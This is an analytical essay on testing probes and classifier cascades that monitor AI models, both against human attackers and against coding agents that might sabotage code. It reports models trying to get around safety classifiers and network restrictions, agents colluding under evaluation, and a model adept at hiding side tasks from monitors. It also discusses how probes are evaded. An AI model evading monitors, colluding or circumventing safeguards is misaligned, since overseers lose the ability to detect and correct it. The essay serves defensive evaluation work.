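Deployments also differ in how they respond to an alarm. According to the mirrored system card *claude fable 5*, when the classifiers on Fable 5 detect cyber use, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, takes over. A false alarm then gives the customer a somewhat worse answer instead of none. An evader succeeds by getting Fable 5's help, so an evaluator should compare the reply with what Opus 4.8 would have written.

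The Opus 5 card reports that, in Anthropic's internal use, monitoring caught the model trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or more rarely to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish users' tasks rather than pursue a goal of its own, and that the monitoring found no evasion of oversight. These results cover only what the monitoring detected, so they would miss any successful evasion of it. If the monitoring caught only 10% of attempts like those reported, a detected rate of 0.01% would correspond to a true rate of 0.1%.

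### "An attacker with full access evaded this probe, so it is useless here"

Suppose a provider keeps its model's weights secret and plans to use a probe in a cascade. In a test, an attacker with full access evaded the same probe in 90% of attempts. This result is relevant to the provider because it shows that the model can produce harmful replies without the activations the probe detects. But it would show that the probe is useless to this provider only if the differences in the table didn't matter.

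| | Test | Deployment | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Model weights, probe and threshold | Prompts, replies and blocks | Let skilled attackers use only prompts, with the same feedback as customers |
| Target | One probe | Probe and second classifier | Attack the whole cascade, and record which stage failed |
| Refitting | Frozen probe | Provider adds caught attacks to the training data | Refit the probe, then give the attackers another chance |
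| Effort | Ample computing power | Limited time and accounts | Measure evasion at several budgets |
| Alternative | None | A language-model classifier, or no monitor | Run the same attacks on the alternatives at the same false-positive rate |

Success with full access doesn't imply success with prompts alone, so the test doesn't show that customers could evade the deployed probe. The provider can't assume that prompts would fail, though, since one rewrite was enough to get many requests past the Gemini probe. The provider should therefore have skilled people test the system with customer access before dismissing the objection.

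Refitting the probe on past attacks might help less than the provider hopes, because the refitted probe may catch those attacks but miss slightly different ones. A fair test therefore needs a second round in which the attackers can respond to the refitted probe.

A probe may be worth having even if determined attackers can evade it. Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful requests a day, of which 950 are undisguised and 50 come from people who can evade the probe every time. If the probe catches 60% of the undisguised requests, it stops 570 a day. If the requests were for insults or simple fraud, that would be a considerable benefit at almost no cost. If they were for help with biological weapons, the 50 from skilled people could matter more than all the others, and the provider would need another safeguard against them.

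If the provider replaced the selected Gemini probe with the language model Flash Lite, it would pay far more and stop three more of the 431 reworded requests. The objection that the probe is useless has to mean that it is worse than the available alternatives, and testing the probe alone can't show that.

The objection is much stronger if the weights are public or stolen, because an attacker can then develop prompts on a private copy. If more than a few of those prompts also work on the hosted system, the full-access result comes close to describing the deployment.

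### "This probe survived red-teaming, so it will hold against a model that wants to evade"

Suppose a company has a probe that, as part of a system like Anthropic's, withstood more than 1,700 hours of attacks by outside testers. The company wants to use the same probe to watch its own coding agents for sabotage. It reasons that a model is unlikely to defeat the probe if so many motivated people couldn't.

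| | Red-teaming | Company's own agents | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Answers about weapons | Sabotage of code | Measure recall on labelled sabotage by this model, before applying any pressure |
| Evader | People who write prompts | A model that writes its own replies and chooses its actions | Instruct and help the model to evade, and compare with ordinary tasks |
| Success | Detailed answers to at least six of eight questions | One harmful change that nobody notices | Count misses per act and per episode |
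| Earlier pressure | None on the model's weights from the testers | Training may have favoured low scores | Compare with a training run that had no such pressure |
| Version | One model at one time | A series of updated models | Repeat the test after each update |

The difference in behaviour comes first because it can make the other differences irrelevant. A probe that learned to recognise text about weapons may give a low score to a subtle bug in a payment system. The model would then escape detection without trying to evade the probe. The company won't know whether the probe can detect sabotage until it has measured the probe's recall on it.

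Even if the probe passes that test, the company can't infer the model's chances of evading the probe from the testers' failures, because the testers and the model each have options the other lacks. The testers could spend weeks on one attack, compare many attempts and use other software, which the model usually can't do within a task. But the testers couldn't change what the model decides to write, when it decides to misbehave, or the weights that produce its activations, which months of training have shaped.

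The rate of one vulnerability in 198,000 queries counts general methods for getting answers to at least six of the eight questions. The company might also mistake it for the share of harmful replies that the monitor fails to flag. A monitor could miss many individual replies without anyone finding a general method. One miss may be enough for sabotage to succeed, and an agent that commits many harmful acts has many chances to be missed.

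There is still little direct evidence about models that know they are being watched. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), researchers told agents based on Qwen3-32B that they were taking part in an evaluation, and the agents still colluded. AUROC on unfamiliar kinds of data fell by 0.03 to 0.07 for four of the five detection methods and rose from 0.55 to 0.66 for the weakest. The small drops are mildly reassuring, but the agents were told only about the evaluation. They were not given a description of the probes or instructed to evade them, and they had no apparent reason to do so. The researchers also generated new conversations for this test, so the changes in AUROC could come from different wording.

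In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ranks the model among the best it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at carrying out hidden side tasks without getting caught. The company calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. It is right to call the evidence weak, because a model that can keep something out of its written reasoning may be unable to keep it out of its activations. An activation probe might even be most useful with such a model, provided that the company tests the probe on covert tasks the model has completed successfully.

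The assisted test in the table would provide the most direct evidence. The company could give the model sabotage tasks in an isolated environment, a description of the probe and some feedback on its scores. The result would apply only to this version of the model on these tasks.
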